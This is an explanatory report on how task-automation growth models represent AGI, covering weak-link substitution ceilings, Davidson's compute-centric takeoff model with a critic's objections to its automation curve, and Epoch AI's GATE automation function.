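# How AGI arrival is encoded as parameters in task-automation growth models

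## What a task-automation growth model is, and where AGI enters it

A task-automation growth model is a mathematical model of an economy in which production consists of many tasks and machines gradually take these tasks over from people. Economists use such models to study how automation affects the growth of output, the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. Joseph Zeira published an early one in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones later treated artificial intelligence as the newest stage in a long process of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and much of the recent work on AI and growth builds on their model.

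Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Task-automation growth models have no variable for AGI. Their equations contain quantities such as computing power, capital, workers and the share of tasks that machines can do, so modellers must express AGI in terms of those quantities to study its effect on growth. The parameter or function that represents AGI is the model's encoding of it. Modellers use several encodings, which are not interchangeable.

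### Tasks, people and machines

A task-automation growth model places every task in the economy on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from easiest to hardest to automate. The share of tasks automated, f, is a point on that line. Machines can do every task below f, and only people can do the rest. The list of tasks usually stays fixed, while the way each task is done changes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the example of tilling the soil, which has always been a task in farming but was done first with hand tools, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

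Within a single task, a person and a machine are perfect substitutes. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, counts the machines as "digital workers". One digital worker is the amount of AI needed to match one person on that task, and the supply of the task is the number of people plus the number of digital workers. Only people do the tasks beyond f.

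Substitution between tasks is much harder. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and the models discussed here set it below 1, which makes every task essential. The models calculate total work by raising the quantity of each task to the power ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, averaging the results over all tasks, and raising that average to the power 1/ρ. In GATE, this total is a "labour composite", a measure of all the work in the economy, which combines with capital (such as buildings and equipment) to produce output.

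When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a negative power turns very large quantities into very small contributions. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. At that value, if half of all tasks run at 100 times their old level and the other half do not change, the composite rises only 2.7 times. If the first half runs at a million times its old level, the composite rises 2.9 times. The unchanged tasks hold the total back and are called weak links. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computer users now have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

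### How far partial automation can go

Even if machines supply a share f of the tasks in unlimited quantity, the labour composite still has a ceiling, which we can derive with a few lines of algebra.

Start from an economy in which people do everything, with one unit of labour on each task, so that the composite equals 1. Machines now take over the share f. An unlimited quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated tasks add nothing to the average. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now has 1/(1 − f) units of labour. The average over all tasks is therefore (1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives:

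Ceiling with reallocation = (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive the same term, as do Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory. They explain that when the set of human tasks halves, each remaining human task gets twice as much labour, and those are the tasks in short supply. In the algebra, automation acts like an improvement in workers rather than in machines, while the existing capital has to cover more tasks.

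GATE also has a setting in which displaced workers never find another task. Each remaining task then keeps its one unit of labour, the average is just 1 − f, and the ceiling is lower:

Ceiling without reallocation = (1 − f)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

This can be checked against an example in Epoch AI's documentation for GATE. With ρ = −0.5, labour allocated evenly across tasks and the input to a third of tasks set to infinity, the documentation reports that output rises by a factor of 2.25, which equals (2/3)^(−2). If the labour displaced from that third had moved to other tasks, the factor would be about 3.4. Strictly, 2.25 is the gain in the labour composite. Output in GATE depends on the composite to the power 0.65 and on capital to the power 0.35, so it would rise by a factor of about 1.7 at first and reach 2.25 only once capital had grown in proportion.

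The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of the composite in an economy where people do every task.

| Share of tasks automated (f) | σ ≈ 0.61, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ ≈ 0.61, workers do not move | σ = 0.3, workers do not move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 345 | 27 | 35 | 2.7 |

For any f below 1 the ceiling is finite, and most of the gain comes as f approaches 1. At σ ≈ 0.61, going from 30% to 50% of tasks a little more than doubles the ceiling, while going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by about 60. The choice of σ has little effect on the ceiling at 30% but a very large one at 90%. Encoding AGI as 90% of tasks therefore has very different economic implications from encoding it as 100%, even if the two descriptions sound alike.

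The ceilings also assume that machines are plentiful. Trammell and Korinek's minimum condition is that there is at least as much capital per automatable task as labour per non-automatable task. With less capital than that, it makes sense for people to keep working on tasks that machines could do, and the shortage of machines limits output more than f does.

### What value σ should take

Nobody has directly measured substitution between tasks, so modellers borrow estimates of a related quantity, the ease with which capital replaces labour. For *GATE*, Epoch AI took a rough midpoint between long-run estimates of 0.45 and 0.87 for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because of Havranek, Gechert and colleagues' *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, a meta-analysis of 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The published estimates average 0.9, but the mean falls to 0.3 after corrections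 for publication bias and two methodological problems.

Jones and Tonetti add that even a good estimate of this kind is an upper bound on σ. When wages rise, firms also change which tasks they automate, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks really are. They also note that the share of US private business income going to computing equipment and software fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while the amount of computing power grew enormously, as expected if σ is below 1.

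Their argument for setting σ below the capital-labour estimates seems right, but it is much less clear how far below it should be. Both 0.3 and 0.61 are defensible, and all of the evidence comes from economies in which f changed slowly. Epoch AI acknowledges that a constant σ is a simplification and that the real pattern probably changes over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports elasticities between 0.5 and 0.67 in calibrated models of AI-driven growth, while its own range is 0 to 0.83.

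### Effective compute

In models that come out of AI forecasting, growth in effective compute pushes f upward. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year. Physical computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and effective compute is measured in eFLOP. If developers train a system with 10^26 FLOP, using algorithms that need a tenth of the computation the base year's algorithms needed for the same result, the training run counts as 10^27 eFLOP. That is one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, above the physical figure. According to the studies Epoch AI draws on, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every 8 to 16 months, so better algorithms account for a good part of the growth in effective compute.

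Compute has two uses in these models. Training compute creates an AI system and determines which tasks it can do, and therefore f. Runtime compute runs copies of the trained system and determines how many digital workers perform each automated task. Developers pay for training once and can then run as many copies as their hardware allows.

Putting all progress on one scale has drawbacks, several of which Epoch AI itself lists. Some techniques, such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones, yet they count as effective compute like any other efficiency gain. Some improvements may help large systems much more than small ones. The scale also leaves out data. These problems make the step from compute to tasks one of the weaker parts of the model, which can therefore predict automation too early or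 too late.

### Why machine labour raises growth

The ceiling formula applies to the level of output. If f rises to 0.5 and stops, output moves toward a higher level and the extra growth fades. Lasting fast growth requires a different mechanism.

In an ordinary growth model, people can save part of their output and use it to build more capital, but they cannot build more workers. Each extra machine has fewer people to work with and adds less than the one before, so saving alone cannot sustain growth. AI that replaces workers removes this limit, because output can be spent on chips that run digital workers, which produce more output. Economists say that labour has become accumulable. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the extreme case, in which a machine can do everything a person can. The growth rate then depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that number keeps rising,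 growth speeds up. For example, the number of machines could double in the first year and triple in the second.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) develops this into three separate arguments, one of which concerns ideas. A new idea raises the productivity of every worker and machine at once, so doubling all inputs, including ideas, more than doubles output. In the past, the number of people limited this feedback. If output can buy researchers, growth accelerates, provided that ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu use a published estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find in the US economy, and find that the condition holds even with noticeably diminishing returns to capital and machine labour.

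Their next argument holds technology constant, so growth doesn't depend on new ideas. Output depends on labour to the power 0.7 and capital to the power 0.3, and investors can buy digital workers at a fixed price. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They base the price on an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At roughly 2 × 10^18 operations per dollar per year, a digital worker as efficient as a brain costs about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is ordinary for rich countries.

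The remaining argument is that if machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years, output has to climb to its new level in that time, so growth is very high for a while even if it later subsides. At σ ≈ 0.61, a rise in f from 0 to 0.5 with abundant machines multiplies the labour composite by 5.8. That is growth of 19% a year if the rise takes ten years, or 42% a year if it takes five.

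The calculation with the $15,000 worker relies on the strong assumption that the AI replaces an average worker completely. If humans still perform a share of the tasks, the composite stays under its ceiling no matter how fast digital workers multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they take regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy seriously as obstacles. According to Trammell and Korinek, however, full automation still raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold if land earns 5% of income.

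"Explosive growth" has two meanings in this literature. In forecasting work it means output growth above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu require gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest previous annual value, so that a recovery from a disaster does not count. In theoretical papers it means growth whose rate keeps rising without limit, in some models until output becomes infinite at a finite date. Steady growth of 35% a year meets only the forecasting definition, while growth that rises without limit from 2% meets the theoretical one even though it can stay below 30% for decades. This report compares encodings by their acceleration date, the first date at which a model's annual output growth passes a stated rate, which is 30% unless another is given.

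### From a milestone to a parameter

AGI, as defined at the start, is a milestone in what a system can do. Trammell and Korinek contrast it with transformative AI, which they define by its economic effect. AI is transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth.

Either milestone can come without the other. A system that handles all cognitive tasks leaves physical work to people unless robots advance as quickly, and a machine that can do a job will not replace a worker while it costs more than the worker's wage. Conversely, in a result by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that Trammell and Korinek discuss, capital and labour become perfect substitutes at the margin before machines can do every task. This happens if f rises faster than the economy can build machines. People then keep working alongside machines in automated tasks, where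 one more machine does the same work as one more person.

A growth model needs to know which tasks machines can do, when, and in what quantity. Modellers have expressed the arrival of AGI in five main ways:

- a compute threshold, the amount of effective training compute at which AI can do every task, as in Tom Davidson's compute-centric model;
- an automation curve, which gives f at each level of effective compute and has AGI as its end point, as in GATE;
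- a share of tasks, with AGI at f = 1 or close to it and no reference to compute, as in Jones and Tonetti's model;
- a residue of tasks that machines never take over, so that f stops short of 1 however capable AI becomes;
- a speed, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

Unlike the other encodings, an automation speed doesn't specify when AGI arrives, but the ceiling formula converts it directly into growth. If machines are abundant and take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the labour composite grows at a constant rate. Growth of 30% a year requires a fraction of about a tenth at σ ≈ 0.61 and about a sixth at σ = 0.3. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration to the US private business sector, the fraction starts at 1.7%.

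## AGI as a training-compute threshold: Davidson's compute-centric model

A compute threshold is the most direct way to represent AGI in a growth model. Tom Davidson built the best-known such model at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses it to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model also gives a date for AGI. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations, and built a public website where readers can enter their own parameters (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

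### The threshold, the gap and the curve

Davidson uses AGI in its usual sense, but also counts many systems working together as AGI. His best guess for the full-automation threshold, T, is 10^36 eFLOP, with 2020 as the base year. He adapted the figure from Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast, and others have since revised it. When he was writing, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so T was more than 11 orders of magnitude larger.

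The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent on the run. In this framework, better algorithms only multiply the effect of compute. An outside reviewer of the draft disputed this in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, citing measurements in which the advantage of transformers, the design behind current language models, over an older type of network grew with the size of the training run. If that trend is extrapolated from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, one such design change would be worth about 150 times more than it appears to be at today's scale.

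T only determines when AI can perform all cognitive tasks. To model the years before that, Davidson adds the FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can perform 20% of those tasks, weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. His best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% point at 10^32 eFLOP. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as automated driving could account for 5%, and by 50% AI may already be transforming the economy.

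The evidence on the size of the gap is weak and conflicting. Among humans, a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, which suggests a gap of only 1 or 2 OOM if the relationship holds far outside the measured range. Language models seem likely to need about 4 OOM more compute to master some benchmarks than others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do. If easy tasks need training with feedback after ten seconds and hard ones need feedback after a month, the gap exceeds 5 OOM. On the other hand, the tasks within a job are so interconnected that AI able to take over a fifth of the work without much reorganisation may be nearly able to take over all of it. Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible.

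The reviewer objected to how he combined these estimates. Brain-size comparisons and the spread between benchmarks each give a minimum for the gap, so the combined estimate should be the largest of these minimums, not an average. The objection seems correct, and it suggests that the gap is wider than 4 OOM.

The model also needs a compute requirement for every other share of tasks. The code derives them all from T and the gap. Let u be one seventh of the FLOP gap, measured in OOM. The automation curve then passes through these points:

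| Share of cognitive tasks (f) | Distance below T | Effective compute if T = 10^36 and the gap is 4 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10^36 |
| 50% | 4u | 10^33.7 |
| 20% | 7u | 10^32 |
| 10% | 8.5u | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 9.5u | 10^30.6 |
| 0% | 10.5u | 10^30 |

Between these points, the code interpolates on a logarithmic scale. Davidson argues in the *Takeoff speeds report*, his full account of the model, that each further OOM should unlock more tasks than the last, because recent OOMs had unlocked very few.

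The lower part of the curve has less support. The stretch from 0% to 20% is 3.5u long, half as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%. Davidson writes that he would expect the lower stretch to be at least as long as the upper one, but he shortened it because a long lower stretch conflicts with present-day evidence when T is low. For example, with T at 10^30 and a gap of 4 OOM, equal stretches would mean that AI could do 1% of tasks after a training run of about 10^22 FLOP. Developers had already passed that level, yet AI earned far less than the $500 billion a year that 1% of tasks is worth.

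### Wake-up

The model switches AI investment to higher growth rates once AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson calls the switch "wake-up", because he expects companies and governments to recognise AI's economic and strategic potential around then. The world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, so 6% of tasks is worth about $3 trillion. AI revenues when he wrote were between $10 billion and $100 billion. Interpolating on the curve puts the 6% threshold at 9.3u below T, or about 10^30.7 eFLOP with the best-guess values.

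After wake-up, spending on the largest training run roughly triples every year as developers devote a growing fraction of the world's chips to it. Once that fraction reaches a cap, spending doubles about every three years, a rate based partly on how fast munitions production has grown in wartime. Wake-up also raises annual growth in hardware research resources from about 4% to 17%, and in the software research workforce from about 20% to 25%.

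Wake-up barely changes the software rate, so it acts mainly through chips and training budgets. Its effect on chip design is slow because progress in the model depends on all the research done so far. If annual hardware research spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

Davidson calls these investment assumptions "hacky", and a single switch is crude, whereas investment in *GATE* responds to AI developments throughout. This crudeness affects the AGI date because the timing of the switch depends on the bottom of the automation curve, the part with the least support.

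### AI that speeds up its own research

At each small time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, finds f on the automation curve, and checks that there is enough runtime compute to replace the people who do the automatable tasks. There usually is enough, since Davidson estimates that by the time anyone trains AGI at T = 10^36, the world will have the compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it.

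Three production functions then turn capital, labour and effective compute into goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their output determines how much capital and compute are available at the next step, and therefore how large the next training run can be. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains how the functions fit together.

The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the effect on research with a simplified formula. If L is the number of human researchers and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, then:

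Research input = L^(1 − f) × C^f

The growth rate of research input is therefore (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. Effective compute grows much faster than the workforce, so research speeds up as f rises. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and the software workforce at 25%, AI becomes the larger source of growth when f reaches about a quarter. Davidson thinks 35% is more realistic after accounting for weak links.

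The full model includes weak links by setting ρ to −0.5 (σ of about 0.67). The ceiling formula with reallocation then implies that unlimited AI labour on half of all cognitive tasks can raise total cognitive work at most eightfold. Davidson assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other work, so when AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already be able to do 40% of those in AI research.

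How far this feedback goes depends on the returns to research. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research doubles the efficiency of algorithms about 1.25 times, making them 2.4 times as efficient. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, one doubling of cumulative research lets the same chips run 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but it takes less time because there are more than twice as many researchers. Software progress keeps accelerating without new chips as long as each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of efficiency, and it slows down if the yield is below one. Davidson's estimate is only slightly above one, and he expects returns to fall as algorithms approach physical limits.

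As an example of the speed this implies, the *Takeoff speeds report* supposes that, when AGI arrives, doubling the efficiency of algorithms takes 4 million researcher-years, about 100 times as much as at the time of writing. A developer that trained AGI with 10^32 eFLOP over four months could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the training hardware. Those copies would double algorithmic efficiency in under a month if large experiments did not hold them up.

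### The dates the model gave in 2023

In 2023 the model's headline dates were about 2036 for AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and about 2040 for AI that could automate all of them. Different runs gave somewhat different results:

| Run | Full automation of cognitive tasks | Takeoff, 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Best-guess parameters | 2044 | about 5 years |
| 10,000 random draws, median | 2043 | 2.9 years |
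| Random draws with a median T of about 10^31, median | 2033 | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI's description of the model, median | 2045 | 3.6 years |

The random draws give a shorter takeoff than the best-guess run partly because they exclude parameter combinations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This removes many of the wide gaps and lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The date of full automation varies widely across the draws, with a tenth reaching it before 2030 and another tenth not reaching it before 2100.

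Much of the speed of takeoff comes from AI's contribution to its own development. Davidson estimates that, with best-guess parameters, takeoff would last about 12 years without this contribution. A similar comparison in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14 years without it and 5 with it.

The dates in the table treat T as fixed, but a developer can often make up for a smaller training run by letting the trained system think for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. With enough runtime compute for trillions of copies, he estimates that this trade-off could lower the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOM and bring the date forward by about five years. Subtracting five years from 2044 gives roughly the headline date of 2040. The reviewer thought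 the case for the trade-off was strong enough to include it by default. Once it is included, T no longer marks the date of full automation, because large numbers of less capable systems can automate all tasks before a training run reaches T.

None of these dates is an acceleration date, but we can work one out from Davidson's figures for world output growth in the years before full automation, when AI can do all cognitive tasks. In the median results, output doubles every 8.4 years (about 9% growth a year) at five years before full automation, and every 2.4 years (about 33% a year) at two years before. Growth therefore passes 30% a little more than two years before full automation, or in about 2041 if full automation comes in 2043. Davidson warns that these growth rates are too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

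The fast growth may not last, either. In the model, physical capital performs a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold. Spread over a five-year takeoff, this one-time gain amounts to growth of 43% a year. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a shortage of capital then holds output back, and many decades pass before the capital stock doubles every year. Davidson considers this delay unrealistic. It arises because AI in the model speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not other research, so technology in the rest of the economy improves at a preset rate.

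### Why harder tasks bring wake-up forward

A critic who examined the code found that, oddly, wake-up comes about 2.5 years earlier if we assume the hardest cognitive tasks need 1,000 times more compute than we thought, perhaps because they require very large reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and error). This assumption raises T from 10^36 to 10^39. The estimate for easy tasks doesn't change, so AI still reaches 20% at 10^32 eFLOP, and the gap widens from 4 to 7 OOM.

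The cause is the way the code spaces the points on the curve. Call the gap G, and let k be the number of u's by which a given share of tasks lies below T. The compute requirement for that share, in powers of ten, is:

Requirement = T − k × G/7

The 20% point has k = 7, so it lies at T − G. If we hold that point fixed and call it A, then T = A + G, and the formula becomes:

Requirement = A − (k − 7) × G/7

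Every share below 20% has a k greater than 7, so its requirement falls as the gap widens. For wake-up, k is 9.3 and the requirement is A − 0.33G, so widening the gap from 4 to 7 OOM lowers the requirement by almost exactly 1 OOM. We would expect a head start of 2.5 years if effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year before wake-up.

Wake-up can come earlier even when the 20% and 100% points both require more training compute. In OOM, the wake-up requirement is T − 1.33G, so it falls whenever the gap widens by more than three-quarters of the rise in T. The critic's example starts from the estimates of the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, with T at 3 × 10^29 and a gap of 2 OOM. Raising T to 10^33 and the gap to 5 OOM roughly triples the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of tasks. But the wake-up requirement, for AI that can do 6% of tasks, drops from about 10^26.8 to 10^26.4.

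The critic wrote an alternative curve that matches Davidson's at his best-guess values but sets the compute requirements for the easiest tasks as fixed fractions of the requirement for automating 20% of tasks. The requirements for 10%, 5% and 0% of tasks are about 14%, 3.7% and 1% of that amount. The requirement for 50% is a weighted average of the requirements for 20% and 100%, with a weight of about 0.5% on the 100% requirement.

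The critic then compared the two curves in two scenarios. The first is the case above, in which only the hardest tasks turn out to be harder. In the second, a new technique, such as having models reason step by step in writing, takes AI from 20% of tasks to 100% with almost no extra training compute, so T falls to 10^32 and the gap shrinks to almost nothing. The table gives the requirements in powers of ten.

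| Share of tasks | Both curves, best guess | Harder final tasks, Davidson | Harder final tasks, critic | Clever technique, Davidson | Clever technique, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 39 | 39 | 32 | 32 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 | 32 | 32 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 30.7 | 29.7 | 30.7 | 32 | 30.7 |

With harder final tasks, wake-up and the 20% date don't change on the critic's curve, and takeoff lasts 11 years, compared with 8.6 years on Davidson's curve. In the clever-technique story, Davidson's curve puts every task at 10^32, so wake-up comes three years later than in the best-guess run, even though the easy tasks are no harder. This delay offsets most of the gain from the lower threshold, and AGI arrives only a little over a year sooner. On the critic's curve, wake-up doesn't change and AGI arrives 3.4 years sooner. Takeoff lasts a little over nine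 months on either curve.

A clever new technique could plausibly take AI to AGI. The reviewer thought this might happen within a few years, and that the model could not really represent it.

Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched above the 20% point, they are probably more bunched below it too. This is reasonable if a single cause, such as how unevenly AI's abilities match human ones, determines the spread of the whole curve. But it doesn't apply to either of the critic's scenarios, in which the new information concerns only the part above 20%. The critic adds that the gap is a separate parameter because bunching may differ along the curve.

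The alternative curve also builds in an assumption. When the gap is wide, its 50% point always lies about 2.3 OOM below T, so making the hardest tasks 1,000 times harder also makes tasks of middling difficulty 1,000 times harder. This helps explain the 11-year takeoff. The critic offers the curve to expose the assumptions in the original, not to replace it.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson accepts that a different curve would change the results "somewhat", but he expects the size of the gap to matter much more than the exact shape. The shape is minor compared with the threshold, since lowering the median T by 5 OOM moves the AGI date by a decade. But shifts of two or three years are as long as the median takeoff. In the clever-technique story, the critic found that AGI arrives a little over two years earlier if the lower stretch is about as long as the upper one, as Davidson himself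 believes.

### Does a slower takeoff mean earlier AGI?

In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson argues more generally that if the difficulty of AGI is fixed, a slower takeoff means AGI comes earlier. A slower takeoff implies a wider gap between AGI and the first AI that noticeably speeds up AI research. With T fixed, that first AI must be easier to build, so it arrives sooner and has more time to speed up research. In his simulations, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years.

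Part of the reason is that, in the wake-up formula with T fixed, each extra OOM of gap lowers the wake-up requirement by 1.33 OOM on Davidson's curve and by 1 OOM on the critic's. The effect therefore occurs on both curves, and the disputed shape of Davidson's makes it larger.

A narrow gap implies later AGI if T is fixed, but the relationship tends to reverse when T varies. The same post also argues that the easier AGI is to develop, the faster takeoff will be, because a low threshold leaves no room for a wide gap. Davidson's scenarios follow this pattern, pairing a T of 10^33 with a gap of 3 OOM, 10^36 with 4 and 10^39 with 6, and reaching full automation in 2038, 2044 and 2050 respectively. Learning only that takeoff will be slow should therefore usually make someone expect AGI later. The reviewer found the link between a narrow gap and late AGI counterintuitive enough to ask for a warning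 wherever it appears, and wanted to see how the results change when parameters vary together.

The critic's objection applies even with T fixed. The model lets us widen the gap without changing anything else, but in the real world, whatever makes takeoff slow may also delay AGI in other ways. If takeoff is slow because AI is hard to fit into existing work, the remaining human tasks may hold research back more than Davidson assumes. Companies may also want only systems that are cheap to run, which would rule out using a lot of runtime compute to make up for a smaller training run. The critic represented this by widening the gap to 7 OOM, lowering ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25 (a σ of 0.44 instead of 0.67) and removing the trade-off between training and runtime compute. With the same T, these changes made takeoff slower and AGI later.

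Removing the trade-off probably accounts for much of that delay, since Davidson credits it with about five years. Someone who doubts that difficult integration would stop developers from using spare compute in their own research can reasonably reject the example, but the logic of the objection still holds. Davidson's simulations show what happens when one parameter changes by itself, and he would need a separate argument that the causes of a slow takeoff do not also delay AGI. The critic finds no such argument in his work. Davidson's claim accurately describes how the gap works in the model, but it is weak evidence about what we could infer from a slow takeoff in practice.

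A related claim in the companion post has the same weakness. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without raising T to at least 10^38, and he concludes that takeoff will not last that long unless AGI is very hard to develop. The critic describes a world in which AI automates the easy tasks quickly, the harder ones must wait for high-quality data, and disappointed investors pull back. Takeoff could then be long even with a moderate T. The model cannot produce this outcome because it leaves out data and investment never falls after wake-up.

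## AGI as the end point of an automation curve: Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI released GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. In the model, a single decision-maker divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research, and knows from the start how much compute full automation will take. AGI is the point where the automation curve reaches 100% of tasks. Because the decision-maker anticipates that point, it affects spending and growth long before any training run reaches it. Unlike Davidson's model, GATE has no preset level of automation at which AI investment speeds up.

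### The shape of the curve

The automation function in *GATE* has three parameters: the share of tasks that AI can do at the start (f₀), the full-automation threshold T, and the FLOP gap Δ, measured in OOM. If C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for runtime compute, and logarithms are to base 10, then:

- f = f₀ when C is below T/10^Δ
- f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ)/Δ when C is between T/10^Δ and T
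- f = 1 when C is above T

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is flat, then a straight ramp, then flat again.

By default, T is 10^36.5 eFLOP, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. Like Davidson's threshold, the figure comes from Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25, an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. The default T is 10.8 OOM above that.

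Epoch AI sets the gap as a fraction of this remaining distance. The default is 0.55 in the paper's list of parameters and in its explanation of the value, but 0.52 in the heading above that explanation. Epoch AI bases 0.55 on several studies that expect AI to be able to automate a substantial amount of work within about a decade, by which time compute growth at the current pace would add about 5 OOM and reach 10^30.5. With a fraction of 0.55, the gap is 5.9 OOM, the ramp starts at about 10^30.6, and each further OOM adds 15 percentage points to f. With 0.52, the ramp starts a third of an OOM higher.

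The gap is also defined slightly inconsistently. The formula for the fraction measures the gap from the compute at which AI can do 20% of tasks, as Davidson does, but in the automation function f is still 10% at that point. The calculations in this section follow the function. Under the formula's definition, the ramp would start about 0.7 OOM earlier.

GATE starts with AI able to do 10% of tasks in 2025 because runtime compute would be worthless at the start of the simulation if AI could do none. As evidence for this value, Epoch AI notes that spending on compute had reached about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which corresponds to 10% of tasks in GATE's production function. It also cites a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that the task content of US production shifted by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Neither figure measures the share of tasks that AI can do,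 so the 10% is best seen as a value that makes the model's starting point fit the data.

GATE's ramp is steeper than Davidson's curve at the bottom and flatter at the top. It automates 15 percentage points of tasks per OOM throughout, whereas Davidson's best-guess values give 10 for the first 20% of tasks and 22 for the last 50%. Davidson argued that each OOM should unlock more tasks than the one before. Epoch AI chose a straight line for simplicity and notes that any other function could replace it.

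Because the gap is defined as a fraction, raising T also raises the start of the ramp, but by less than half as many orders of magnitude (OOM). Moving T from 10^33 to 10^41, the full permitted range, raises the AGI threshold by 8 OOM but the start of the ramp by only 3.6. A user who thinks AGI is extremely hard to build therefore still gets early automation fairly soon, unless they also narrow the gap.

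### Runtime compute brings the milestone forward

Davidson treated the trade-off between training and runtime compute as something that could lower the training requirement by 1 to 3 OOM. In GATE it is part of the definition of C:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

Here C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, ι is the largest factor by which extra runtime compute can still improve performance, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of runtime compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The defaults are ι = 100,000 and m = 2, so extra runtime compute can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, a factor of about 316. Every task therefore becomes feasible once a training run reaches 10^34, rather than the 10^36.5 required without extra runtime compute.

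The table shows the requirements in powers of ten, with the default gap of 0.55.

| Share of tasks AI can do (f) | Training compute without extra runtime compute | Training compute with as much runtime compute as is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start of the ramp) | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| 20% | 31.2 | 28.7 |
| 30% | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| 50% | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 32.0 |
| 90% | 35.8 | 33.3 |
| 100% | 36.5 | 34.0 |

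The factor of 100,000 comes from work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who estimated that developers can increase runtime compute by 2 to 6 OOM in exchange for a smaller training run, depending on the task. Epoch AI took 4 and added 1, because developers currently do the reverse and train models for longer than necessary to make them cheap to run. At one extreme of the permitted ranges (ι = 1,000 and m = 4), runtime compute is worth 0.75 OOM of training, and at the other (ι = 10 million and m = 1) it is worth 7. With T unchanged, the training run that makes every task feasible can therefore be anywhere from 10^29.5 to 10^35.75, a range almost as wide as the uncertainty about T itself.

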